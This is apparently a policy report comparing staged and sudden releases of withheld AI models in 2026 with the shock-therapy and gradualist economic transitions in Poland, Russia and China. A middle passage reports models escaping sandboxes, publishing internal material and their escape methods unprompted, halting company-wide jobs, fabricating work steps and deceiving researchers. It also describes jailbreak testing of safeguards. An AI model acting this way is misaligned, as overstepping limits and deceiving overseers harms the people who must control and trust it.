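# Sudden or gradual release of withheld AI capabilities, tested against the post-Soviet and Chinese transitions

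## What it means to withhold and release an AI capability

An AI developer withholds a capability when it has a working model that can do something new and keeps that model from the public. This can last weeks or months. Then the developer usually, or sometimes a government, has to choose between a sudden release, which opens the capability to everyone at once, and a staged release, which opens it in several steps with a chance to stop between them. The steps may differ by the strength of the model, by function (writing code now, probing networks later) or by group of users.

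Governments have faced a similar choice when reforming whole economies. China began moving from central planning towards markets in 1978, and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union began between 1989 and 1992. Their governments differed over whether to do it all at once or gradually. Economists call these countries the transition economies and have argued about the results ever since. They offer perhaps the fullest record of fast and slow change to a society's rules, so this report tests the arguments about AI against them.

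For AI, the choice was mostly theoretical until 2026. In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of malicious use and then published it in increasingly large versions over nine months, but GPT-2 could do little that mattered outside research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview showed a "striking leap" over its previous best model, and gave the size of that leap as its reason for not making the model generally available. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the company's announcement the day it came out. The model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would be less careful with them. Nine weeks after the announcement, the public could use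 a model of the same class (Fortune, 2026).

### Four decisions that look alike

Talk of "slowing down AI" runs together four decisions that a developer can take separately.

| Decision | Does the model exist? | Who can use it meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing development | Not yet | Nobody |
| Delaying the developer's own use | Yes | Nobody, or a few testers on the staff |
| Restricting access | Yes | Chosen outside organisations, and usually the staff |
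| Delaying public release | Yes | Possibly the staff and chosen outsiders, but not the public |

A company can want to slow AI development and still release what it has. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, its public model, while calling for a synchronised worldwide mechanism to slow work on the most advanced systems.

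Companies delay their own use of a capability less often, or at least they talk about it less. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had missed, so it paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then let some users back in. It cited the episode in support of "iterative deployment", its name for learning from systems in use. "Deployment" here evidently includes use inside the company, so "release" is the safer word for giving outsiders access to a model.

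Withholding means keeping an existing model from the public, whether or not the developer uses it. The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. Withholding a model while using it heavily inside the company keeps that gap open. If the developer doesn't use the model either, the gap closes, but some of the danger remains. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, explains that thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and the model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, all before any public launch. Withholding protects against misuse by the public and the effects of mass adoption. For the other dangers, METR recommended earlier testing, better security and disclosure of how a company handles its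 non-public models.

### Paths from the laboratory to the public

A developer with a finished model can release it to the public in stages, restrict access at first and then widen it, hold the model back and then release it all at once, or use it internally and never release it. Each option has had some defence from a laboratory, but some have had more than others.

OpenAI is the main advocate of releasing AI capabilities to the public in steps. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human intellectual work) "is better than a sudden one". It would give people and institutions time to understand the systems, experience their benefits and drawbacks first-hand, adapt the economy and write rules "while the stakes are relatively low".

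The method rests on a premise about AI progress that OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* set out in early 2025. If progress is discontinuous, with a leap from toy problems to world-changing systems, developers can only practise for the leap, and treating weak models with exaggerated caution is good practice. If progress is continuous, developers learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it had moved from the discontinuous view to the continuous one, and it attributed its handling of GPT-2 to the older view.

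According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history and of favouring release unless somebody has incontrovertible proof of immediate danger. This dispute is more about the burden of proof than about speed, since one can favour small steps and still ask the developer to show that each is safe. GPT-2 is also an odd example of an approach that OpenAI has abandoned, because the company released that model in steps and looked for problems between them.

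Iterative deployment needs small steps, and Mythos Preview was by Anthropic's own account a large one, so the company added a smaller step before it. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, a stage called restricted access, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software and the industry had time to prepare. The group later grew to several hundred organisations concerned with infrastructure, as TechCentral.ie reported. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how Anthropic then split the capability between two releases. Fable 5 was open to all, with safeguards against hacking and against questions on sensitive biology, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The public therefore had the model class in June, but much of the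 hacking ability that had led Anthropic to withhold the model stayed restricted, so a model's release date can be a poor guide to when a capability is released.

The two companies' positions differ less than their wording suggests. OpenAI also foresaw models whose risks would outweigh their benefits, and said it might deploy them in constrained environments or to trusted users.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with two colleagues in 2024, has come closest to defending a long hold followed by a single release. In its founding statement, SSI called itself a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI well beyond human ability. It said it would have no product cycles to distract it and that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

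Sutskever has since softened this position. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in November 2025 whether a straight shot was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in staying out of a commercial "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on everyone in it. But he also thought that superintelligence might take a long time to build, and that there was value in having the best AI out in the world, because reading an essay about a powerful system does not show people what watching one does. Patel added that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever replied that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, since "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", and that the open question was what to release first. He also said that his thinking had shifted over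 the past year towards deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans.

When NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in SSI in July 2026, the joint statement still called SSI a straight-shot laboratory. SSI had released no notable models or papers by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be near. An outsider could not tell from this public record whether SSI had a powerful model or only promising research. The case is therefore good evidence of a plan to withhold but weak evidence about how withholding works.

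None of the three companies argues for giving a very powerful system to everyone on the same day. If that happens, the cause seems more likely to be a rival's launch or a theft than anyone's policy.

OpenAI has partly defended internal use without release, suggesting that for some models a developer might release the tools or technologies the AI develops but not the AI itself. For example, patients could receive a new drug while the developer withheld the system that designed it. METR objected to secret internal use because outsiders would bear the risks without knowing about them or agreeing to them, and a few individuals would decide alone how to use a very powerful system.

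### "Transformative", "sudden" and "withheld"

For decisions about release, a capability is transformative if its general use would change how a large share of people work or how important institutions function. A high exam score is not enough to show this. A model can be transformative in one field, such as software security, and ordinary in most others.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between capability, deployment and societal transformation, which can run on different timetables. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only by 2116. Progress since then has made both dates look late. The wording of such questions shifts the answers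 by a decade or more, but that alone cannot explain a gap of 69 years. The respondents evidently saw building a capable machine and reorganising an economy around it as very different achievements. A developer that releases a model controls part of its deployment and very little of the societal transformation.

A release can be sudden whether or not the developer withheld the model first. On release day, the public gets all the capability the developer has gained since its last public model, which may have built up over a long hold or come from a single training run that finished the week before. ChatGPT reached the public all at once in late 2022, although programmers had been able to use closely related models for months. Mythos Preview was withheld and then opened in stages. A law against withholding models would therefore not prevent sudden jumps in what the public can use, and a developer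 could release a model in stages without ever having withheld it.

A sudden release can also have gradual effects. Sutskever told Patel that a future superintelligence might resemble a brilliant 15-year-old who still has to learn each job, so deployment would include a period of trial and error. Even if everyone got such a system on the same day, its effects could be spread over years. They could come faster if many copies learned different jobs at once and pooled what they learned, as Patel suggested.

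### The vocabulary of the economic transitions

Under central planning, state officials decided what each factory made, who received it and at what price. The state owned the factories and generally covered their losses. Planners kept many prices low, so shortages appeared as queues and empty shelves. Large firms often also ran housing, clinics and nurseries, so workers who lost their jobs could lose these services as well as their wages.

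Price liberalisation lets sellers set their own prices. A government can do it overnight by decree, and prices jump where households hold savings they previously couldn't spend. Privatisation moves state firms to private owners. Selling large firms one at a time takes years, so some governments chose mass privatisation, in which they quickly transferred many firms at once, often by giving citizens vouchers or by handing firms to insiders such as managers and workers. Governments usually paired these reforms with stabilisation, which meant cutting deficits and printing less money, to keep the first jump in prices from turning into lasting inflation.

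A big bang, also called shock therapy, means carrying out all the main reforms at nearly the same time. Poland freed most prices in January 1990, and Russia did the same in January 1992. Even there, some reforms took longer than others, because a ministry can abolish a price list in a day but can't build a working bankruptcy court that quickly. Poland took years to reform its large state firms. Gradualism means carrying out reforms in a sequence, so that later steps can depend on the results of earlier ones. China's best-known method was dual-track pricing. For instance, a steelworks with a planned quota of 100 tonnes delivered those at the planned price and could sell anything above the quota for whatever a buyer would pay.

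Advocates of speed worried most about partial reform, in which a government makes some reforms without the others they depend on. If it frees a monopoly's prices but admits no competitors, the monopoly charges more, and its owners then have a reason to fight the next reform. Gradualists replied that nobody knows beforehand which reform will go wrong, and that a government moving in steps can find out with less harm. By the same reasoning, a staged AI release is gradualist only if the developer is prepared to let the results of one stage change the next, so a release in stages fixed in advance amounts to a big bang spread over time.

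### Four tests

Dislocation, institutional adaptation, reversibility and backlash are the four tests for comparing fast and slow change in both settings.

Dislocation is the number of people who lose their work, or the value of their skills, faster than they can find something else. It depends on the reallocation rate, the share of displaced workers who move to unaffected work each year. It also depends on the length of a stage, because few people can learn a new occupation in nine weeks, even though a software company can repair many flaws in that time.

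Institutional adaptation concerns whether people change laws, courts, regulators and firms' routines before a shock or only after it. OpenAI's case for releasing models publicly in steps relies on people learning after they encounter them. Anthropic gave some organisations early access to its model in the hope that they could prepare beforehand.

Reversibility depends on how hard it is to return to the earlier state after a reform or a release. A government can bring back price controls within days, but it will struggle to recover a factory whose new owner has sold the machines. Likewise, a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot call back weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once it has published them. METR pointed out that part of the problem starts before release, because even if a company stops using a model, thieves can steal it for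 as long as the weights exist.

Backlash is the reaction of voters and other groups who bear the costs, or think they will. They may punish a government for pain that comes all at once, or for pain that drags on past the next election. Secrecy complicates the test for AI. Sutskever predicted to Patel that governments and the public will want to act as AI becomes more visibly powerful. If he is right, withholding a capability delays both the disruption and the political pressure, and voters may first hear of the capability when it is already affecting their jobs.

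## How laboratories and governments hold models back in practice

OpenAI used a simple method to hold back GPT-2, publishing smaller versions first. In February 2019 the company described the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version with 124 million. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and studied whether people and software could recognise the model's writing. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although people found the text convincing and detection software still missed some of it.

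In *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on Anthropic's 2026 model, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's 2019 hold to general precaution, because the company didn't know what it had, and Anthropic's to a specific fear that anyone with a credit card could use Mythos Preview for hacking. A developer with a vague worry can release the model once enough time has passed without harm, while one with a specific worry has to wait until somebody repairs the flaws or builds a safeguard.

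### Before staff can use the model

Anthropic's staff work with early snapshots of a model while the company trains later ones. They used to get a snapshot as soon as tests run during training suggested that it was ready. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that early signs pointed to unusually strong abilities, so the company held a 24-hour review before widespread internal use for the first time. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems, where its coding tools let models act, sometimes with little supervision.

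During the review, only a small group could use the model. Specialists in alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends), interpretability (working out what happens inside it) and security ran about a dozen checks in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming in tests of dangerous abilities, and pressed it to steal its own weights or the company's cryptographic keys, which it refused to do. The team caught it fabricating steps in its work but found no evidence of coherent goals that the company hadn't intended, and recommended going ahead. Research managers reviewed the recommendation, and staff got the model on 24 February.

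The review missed the most serious problems. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs across the company, despite warnings to be careful. Another time, it posted internal material on a public web page against the user's wishes. In one test, a simulated user told it to break out of a sealed computer and send a message. It did so, then published details of its method on several obscure websites without being asked.

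Anthropic gave several reasons for the miss. The worst behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions, which the automated tests imitated badly. With only a day, testers looked for blatant failures. The small group also could not supply the variety of tasks that a whole company does, which is hard to fix because adding testers increases the exposure that the review is meant to limit. The episode is fairly good evidence for OpenAI's view that developers learn things from use that they can't learn from tests. It also shows that developers can learn much of this before the public has the model, if staff use it heavily and someone monitors what it does.

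OpenAI now has a similar gate. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of everything the model does. The company had a recent reason for caution, though it did not involve Astra. According to Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters, agents that OpenAI had created broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

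### Who decides, and on what evidence

After staff begin using a model, the company must decide whether to release it to outsiders. At Anthropic, specialists write up the test results, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judges how the model changes the company's published assessment of catastrophic risk. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that these risks remained low. It states in a footnote to the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing such risks, did not require it to withhold the model. It chose to do so largely because of the model's hacking ability.

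The evidence for such judgements is becoming less objective. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the tests that Anthropic could score objectively, so the company relied more on trends across models and on its staff's impressions. It conceded that these impressions are subjective and may be unreliable. Government bodies and other outside groups also tested the model, but Anthropic made the decision.

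OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra because of a written rule. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, has a "Critical" level for models that can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding them. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework then required OpenAI to slow the model's development until the company had the right safeguards, and that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

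OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering evidence. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws. The company suspected that some of these might have been in the model's training data, so it assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the component that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on them than OpenAI's best public model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by human experts, it built a complete attack on a well-protected browser, in which opening one file was enough to run commands on the victim's computer.

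On 1 September OpenAI announced that it rated its Astra model Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It cited tests in which people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement.

Whether or not the rule was written, the developer judged both how serious the danger was and whether the remedy was adequate. But a written threshold meant that OpenAI had to act on a suspicion before it had proof, and that outsiders could check the company's conduct against a standard it had published in advance.

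### Widening access

Anthropic ended its hold by limiting which requests its new model would answer, without reducing the model's abilities. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June, share one underlying model. In Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen the conversation. When they detect a request about hacking or most of biology and chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

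The evidence that the classifiers worked came mostly from people trying to get around them. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock many forbidden uses. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch. The length of this hold therefore depended partly on staffing, and Anthropic could perhaps have shortened it by moving people to safeguards work sooner.

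Later restrictions varied by function. Anthropic planned a programme in which selected biologists would use the model without its biology restrictions but with its hacking restrictions. OpenAI released Astra to the public but limited its advanced security functions to a small group of testers, and then to a wider programme of defensive work called Daybreak Blue.

Developers staged some releases because they lacked computing capacity, not for safety reasons. Anthropic included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for two weeks and planned to charge separately for it after that until it had enough capacity. A developer without enough capacity may have to release a model in stages even if it thinks the risk is low.

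### The government's thirty days

Until June 2026 the US government had no settled role in holding models back. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

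Agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose with officials which trusted partners would get the model early. The order expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, a draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. The limit applies to the government's review before the developer gives the model to *other trusted partners*, although PBS described it as a review of up to a month before public release. The partners then have their own stage, with no stated length, before the model reaches the public. A developer could therefore follow the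 order and still keep a model from the public for many months. The order's tests also cover only cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

Before this system existed, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to start with a small set of approved partners. A source explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to vet each customer.

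On 26 June about 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, and the officials gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). OpenAI's own rules allowed it to release the model to everyone. It had rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cyber risk, one level below "Critical". In trials with the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one.

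During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company announced the public launch on 7 July and released the model on 9 July.

A source told Axios, in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The official was right about the order's terms, but the request came two weeks after the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal.

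Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Officials had published neither the criteria for approving a customer nor a way to appeal, which supports his point about procedure. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's complaint that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including defenders who need them. OpenAI cooperated anyway because it saw this as the quickest way to a broad release.

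Officials briefed some companies on the new framework in early August, about when the 60 days ran out, but they had not settled much. The companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

### Models that stay back

Later in 2026 OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra but decided not to release it. The model was due in October, and the company expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not launch the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because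 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

These faults were in the model's own behavior, which probably explains why OpenAI dropped it even though Anthropic had found a way to release Fable 5. A classifier that blocks hacking requests helps against dangerous users but does much less about a model that misbehaves on ordinary tasks. In that case, the developer has to retrain the model or wait for a better one. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

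In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index on 28 October, so for a time most people could not use the highest-scoring model on that index.

### The gap between the laboratory and the public

Nobody has kept a regular record of the gap between the models AI companies have internally and those available to the public. Before 2026, outsiders mostly had to infer it from dates that companies disclosed later. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for about seven months it had a much better model than its customers did. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study of how to govern AI that companies use internally, predicted that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the companies that built them.

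Mythos Preview fits that prediction, and its dates are unusually clear. Anthropic's staff used the model for six weeks before the company announced it, and for another nine before the public got a model of the same class. Meanwhile, Anthropic's best public model below the Mythos class improved from Opus 4.6 in April, when the company announced Mythos Preview, to Opus 4.8 by June. After 9 June the gap between internal and public models was close to zero for most requests, but it remained for hacking and most of biology because Opus 4.8 still answered those requests.

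OpenAI's tests give a rough idea of how wide such a gap can be. Seetharaman reported on 1 September that the unreleased Astra was significantly more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's best public model. Sol had found the makings of a browser attack but hadn't completed one, while Astra had. OpenAI doesn't name the browser that Astra broke into, so the two tests may not have been equally hard, but the difference between a partial and a working attack matters a great deal to a defender.

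OpenAI could not make full use of that advantage. After the Hugging Face incident it had stopped some training for two weeks, and it delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. It was therefore slowing development and limiting its own use as well as delaying public release, whereas Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview widely the whole time it was withheld. Outsiders who know only that a company has delayed a release can't tell whether it has also slowed development or limited its own use.

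The gap also reopens quickly. GPT-6 Astra became public on 3 September, and within 25 days OpenAI had tested its intended successor and rejected it.

### How long holds have lasted

| Model | Start of the hold | General release | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full size | February 2019, announcement | November 2019 | Almost 9 months | No strong evidence of misuse of the smaller versions |
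| GPT-4 | August 2022, end of training | March 2023 | About 7 months | Completion of safety work and testing |
| Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use | 9 June 2026, as Fable 5 | 15 weeks | New safeguards; hacking functions stayed restricted |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026, limited preview | 9 July 2026 | 13 days | Government tests and meetings |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, announced delay | 3 September 2026 | 27 days | Stronger safeguards; advanced security functions stayed restricted |
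| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026, decision | None | No end | Replacement by a later model |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By 28 October 2026, selected users | None by that date | Open on that date | Still restricted on that date |

Companies disclose different things, so these holds are measured from different starting points and several of the figures are minimums. GPT-5.6 existed at least a month before its limited preview, and Astra existed for an unknown time before OpenAI announced the delay. If OpenAI had published when internal use of its models began, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, the two companies' holds might look more alike.

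Even by generous estimates, the holds that ended in a general release lasted weeks or months. The longest was GPT-2's, in 2019. Most of these releases also came in stages. GPT-2 came out in four sizes, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to chosen organisations first, and both Fable 5 and Astra reached the public with some functions held back. GPT-5.6 came closest to a sudden release after a hold. Access went from about 20 companies to everyone within 13 days, with more companies due to join in the second week. But 13 days is too short for much to build up, and OpenAI's earlier models were on the market throughout.

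Holding a transformative model for three years and then releasing it to everyone at once would have no direct precedent in AI. The hold would be about four times as long as GPT-2's and ten times as long as Mythos Preview's, and the outside world would have had no intermediate versions to learn from. The AI record can show how safeguards and reviews work over a few months, but it provides little evidence of what happens when a society meets several years of accumulated change in one step. The economic transitions are therefore worth examining despite their distance from AI.

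## What the post-communist transitions can and cannot show

When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, economists had no theory of how to turn a planned economy into a market one. *Ten Years After . . . Transition and Economics* (Roland 2001) lists the surprises that followed. Output collapsed after governments freed prices. Central Europe recovered while most of the former Soviet Union kept shrinking. Organised crime often appeared where economists had expected markets. China, which took little of the economists' advice, grew for two decades.

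### The main cases

Poland's first non-communist government since the Second World War took office in September 1989, when prices were rising by tens of per cent a month. On 1 January 1990 the finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, freed most prices, cut subsidies and opened the country to trade. In a 2002 survey, Roland put the resulting fall in output at about 20% over two years, after which the economy grew again. The government privatised large state firms slowly, but many of their managers began restructuring them anyway, hoping to attract investors.

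Russia freed most prices in January 1992, a few days after the Soviet Union dissolved. Yegor Gaidar, who ran economic policy, could not stop the central bank from lending freely to struggling firms, so inflation continued. Parliament forced him out that December. Later governments reversed some of his reforms but continued mass privatisation. Output fell by about 40% in four years, by Roland's figures, and no lasting recovery began until 1999.

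China began its reforms in 1978 with farming, letting households rather than collectives work the land. As harvests and incomes rose, the government extended the reforms to industry through dual-track pricing, and township and village governments set up thousands of new enterprises. The government reformed the large state firms last. Roland reported that output rose by almost 80% in the decade after 1984.

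Vietnam is hard for gradualists to explain. In 1989, before Poland, it freed most prices at once and made its currency convertible, yet it had no recession. Popov (2007) reports in *Shock Therapy versus Gradualism Reconsidered* that non-oil industry shrank by 6% that year and stagnated the next, but farming and oil production grew, and the whole economy still expanded by 5% to 6% a year.

Some of the slow reformers are just as hard for advocates of speed to explain. Uzbekistan kept most of its controls and lost only 18% of its output between 1990 and 1995, while the Baltic states, which freed their economies faster than the other former Soviet republics, lost 36% to 60%. Belarus began to reform early, but Alexander Lukashenko restored much of the Soviet system after becoming president in 1994, and output still passed its 1989 level within about a decade. Ukraine put off reform until 1994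 and did far worse than any of them.

The later figures in this table come from Popov and from *Post-Communist Transition*, a lecture by Balcerowicz (2002), who designed Poland's reforms.

| Country | Policy | Output in the first years | Output later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Most prices freed in January 1990; large firms privatised slowly | Down about 20% in two years | 127% of the 1989 level in 2000 |
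| Russia | Most prices freed in January 1992; some reforms reversed | Down about 40% in four years | 63% of the 1989 level in 2000 |
| China | Reforms in steps from 1978 | No recession | Up almost 80% in the decade after 1984 |
| Vietnam | Most prices freed in 1989 | Up 5% to 6% a year | Above the 1989 level throughout |
| Baltic states | Fast reform from the early 1990s | Down 36% to 60% | 64% to 83% of the 1989 level in 2000 |
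| Ukraine | Reform postponed until 1994 | Down until 1999 | 42% of the 1989 level in 2000 |
| Uzbekistan | Most controls kept | Down 18% in 1990–95 | Above the 1989 level in 2004 |
| Belarus | Early reforms undone after 1994 | Down until the mid-1990s | Above the 1989 level in 2004 |

China reformed in steps, Ukraine postponed reforms and Belarus reversed them. Writers on both sides of the debate have called all three policies gradualism, but only China's let the results of one step shape the next. An AI developer that withholds a model for a year without letting anyone outside learn from it resembles Ukraine more than China.

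The official figures also exaggerate the falls in output. Communist statisticians counted wasteful investment and unwanted goods as output, and their successors missed much of the unofficial economy. Balcerowicz thinks correcting for this would leave the ranking of countries roughly the same. He left Belarus and Uzbekistan out of his own list because he distrusted statistics from dictatorships. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also removed two of the cases that fit his argument worst.

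Belarus looks less impressive over a longer period. Basharzad (2025), in *In Defence of Shock Therapy*, notes that Poland and Belarus both had a GDP of about $1,700 per head in 1990, but that Poland was projected to reach $24,810 in 2025 and Belarus $8,008. The same article claims that the fast reformers also did better at the start, growing by 1.7% a year from 1989 to 1994, which is hard to reconcile with Poland's fall of about 20%. Iwasaki and Kumo (2016) found that every country in Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union followed a J-shaped path, falling and then rising, but that they differed in how far and for how long they fell.

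### Two schools of reform

Roland sorts the advice that these governments received into two schools. The "Washington consensus", a label for the thinking of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, dominated at first. The "evolutionary-institutionalist" school, which Roland favours, had more followers in universities than among officials. Roland avoids calling the schools "big bang" and "gradualist" because they disagreed about much more than speed. He concedes that he describes the Washington consensus as it stood around 1990 but its rival with ten years of hindsight, which is bound to make his own side look better.

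The deepest disagreement was over uncertainty. The Washington school believed that the planned economies were so inefficient that reform was sure to improve them, and that a government had only to copy a good existing market economy. The evolutionary school replied that nobody knew which ingredients had made West Germany or the United States rich, or whether they would work elsewhere, so reform could leave a whole country much better or much worse off. Roland's examples of the two extremes are West Germany's post-war miracle and the Weimar Republic.

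Reformers who were confident of the result wanted to push through as many changes as possible in the short period after the old regime fell, when its defenders were weak, and to make those changes hard to undo. But if the result was in doubt, changes that were hard to undo could trap a country in a bad outcome, so the evolutionary school preferred to experiment, drop what failed and build support along the way.

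Both schools agreed that many reforms are complementary, meaning that each works much better when the others are in place. Free prices do little good, for example, if loss-making firms can't go bankrupt. The Washington school saw this as the main reason to do everything together. But Roland and the economist Mathias Dewatripont built models in which complementarity can help a government that reforms step by step. Suppose the government starts with a popular reform, such as giving land to farmers, and leaves an unpopular one, such as closing factories, until later. If the first reform goes well, voters learn that they can keep its benefits only by accepting the second, so they are more willing to continue. If it goes badly, the country can reverse it before any factories have closed. Closing the factories first gives voters bad news immediately and strengthens the case for undoing all the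 reforms.

Roland also accuses the Washington school of inconsistency. If reforms depend on one another as strongly as it claims, a half-reformed economy should be unstable and move forward or back rather than get stuck. This is a good objection to models in which the whole electorate decides. It is weaker where a few people profit from partial reform and have the power to preserve it, as Roland himself says happened in Russia. Mass privatisation there created owners strong enough to block tax reform and better law enforcement. Both schools can therefore cite Russia as evidence, the Washington school as a case of a big bang that stopped halfway and Roland's school as a case of a government making an uncertain reform irreversible.

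Both schools wanted a market economy based on private ownership, and few economists on either side objected to stopping inflation quickly where politics allowed it. They disagreed most about how fast to privatise and about whether to abolish the old institutions or use them while building new ones.

Roland concludes that the evolutionary school was right about uncertainty, which seems correct because almost nobody on either side predicted the collapse in output. He calls the record on political strategy more mixed, since rushing to make reform irreversible worked well in Central Europe.

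### What the cross-country studies found

Anyone who only compares how countries were doing after 25 years of transition will probably favour rapid reform. In a 2016 study for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy grouped 29 countries by their progress on an index that runs from 1, for a centrally planned economy, to 4.3, for an advanced market economy. They generally counted a country as a rapid reformer if it gained at least one point in its first three or four years. The rapid reformers ended up with higher incomes, less corruption and better courts. The share of people living on less than two dollars a day stayed low in Central Europe and the Baltics but peaked above 40% in the slower ex-Soviet countries.

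The verdict on fast reform depends heavily on how Russia is classified. Its score rose about as much as Poland's between 1991 and 1994, but the Cato study classes it separately as an "aborted big-bang" because the government did not sustain its reforms. The description is accurate, but setting Russia apart biases a test of speed in favor of fast reform. If fast reform tends to provoke opposition that stops it halfway, that failure is one of its results and should be counted. The study also found that Belarus, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan did slightly better economically than the gradual reformers, and calls this an unresolved puzzle. Russian subsidies worth 10% to 20% of GDP helped Belarus, and Turkmenistan had gas, but the study does not treat these as a full explanation.

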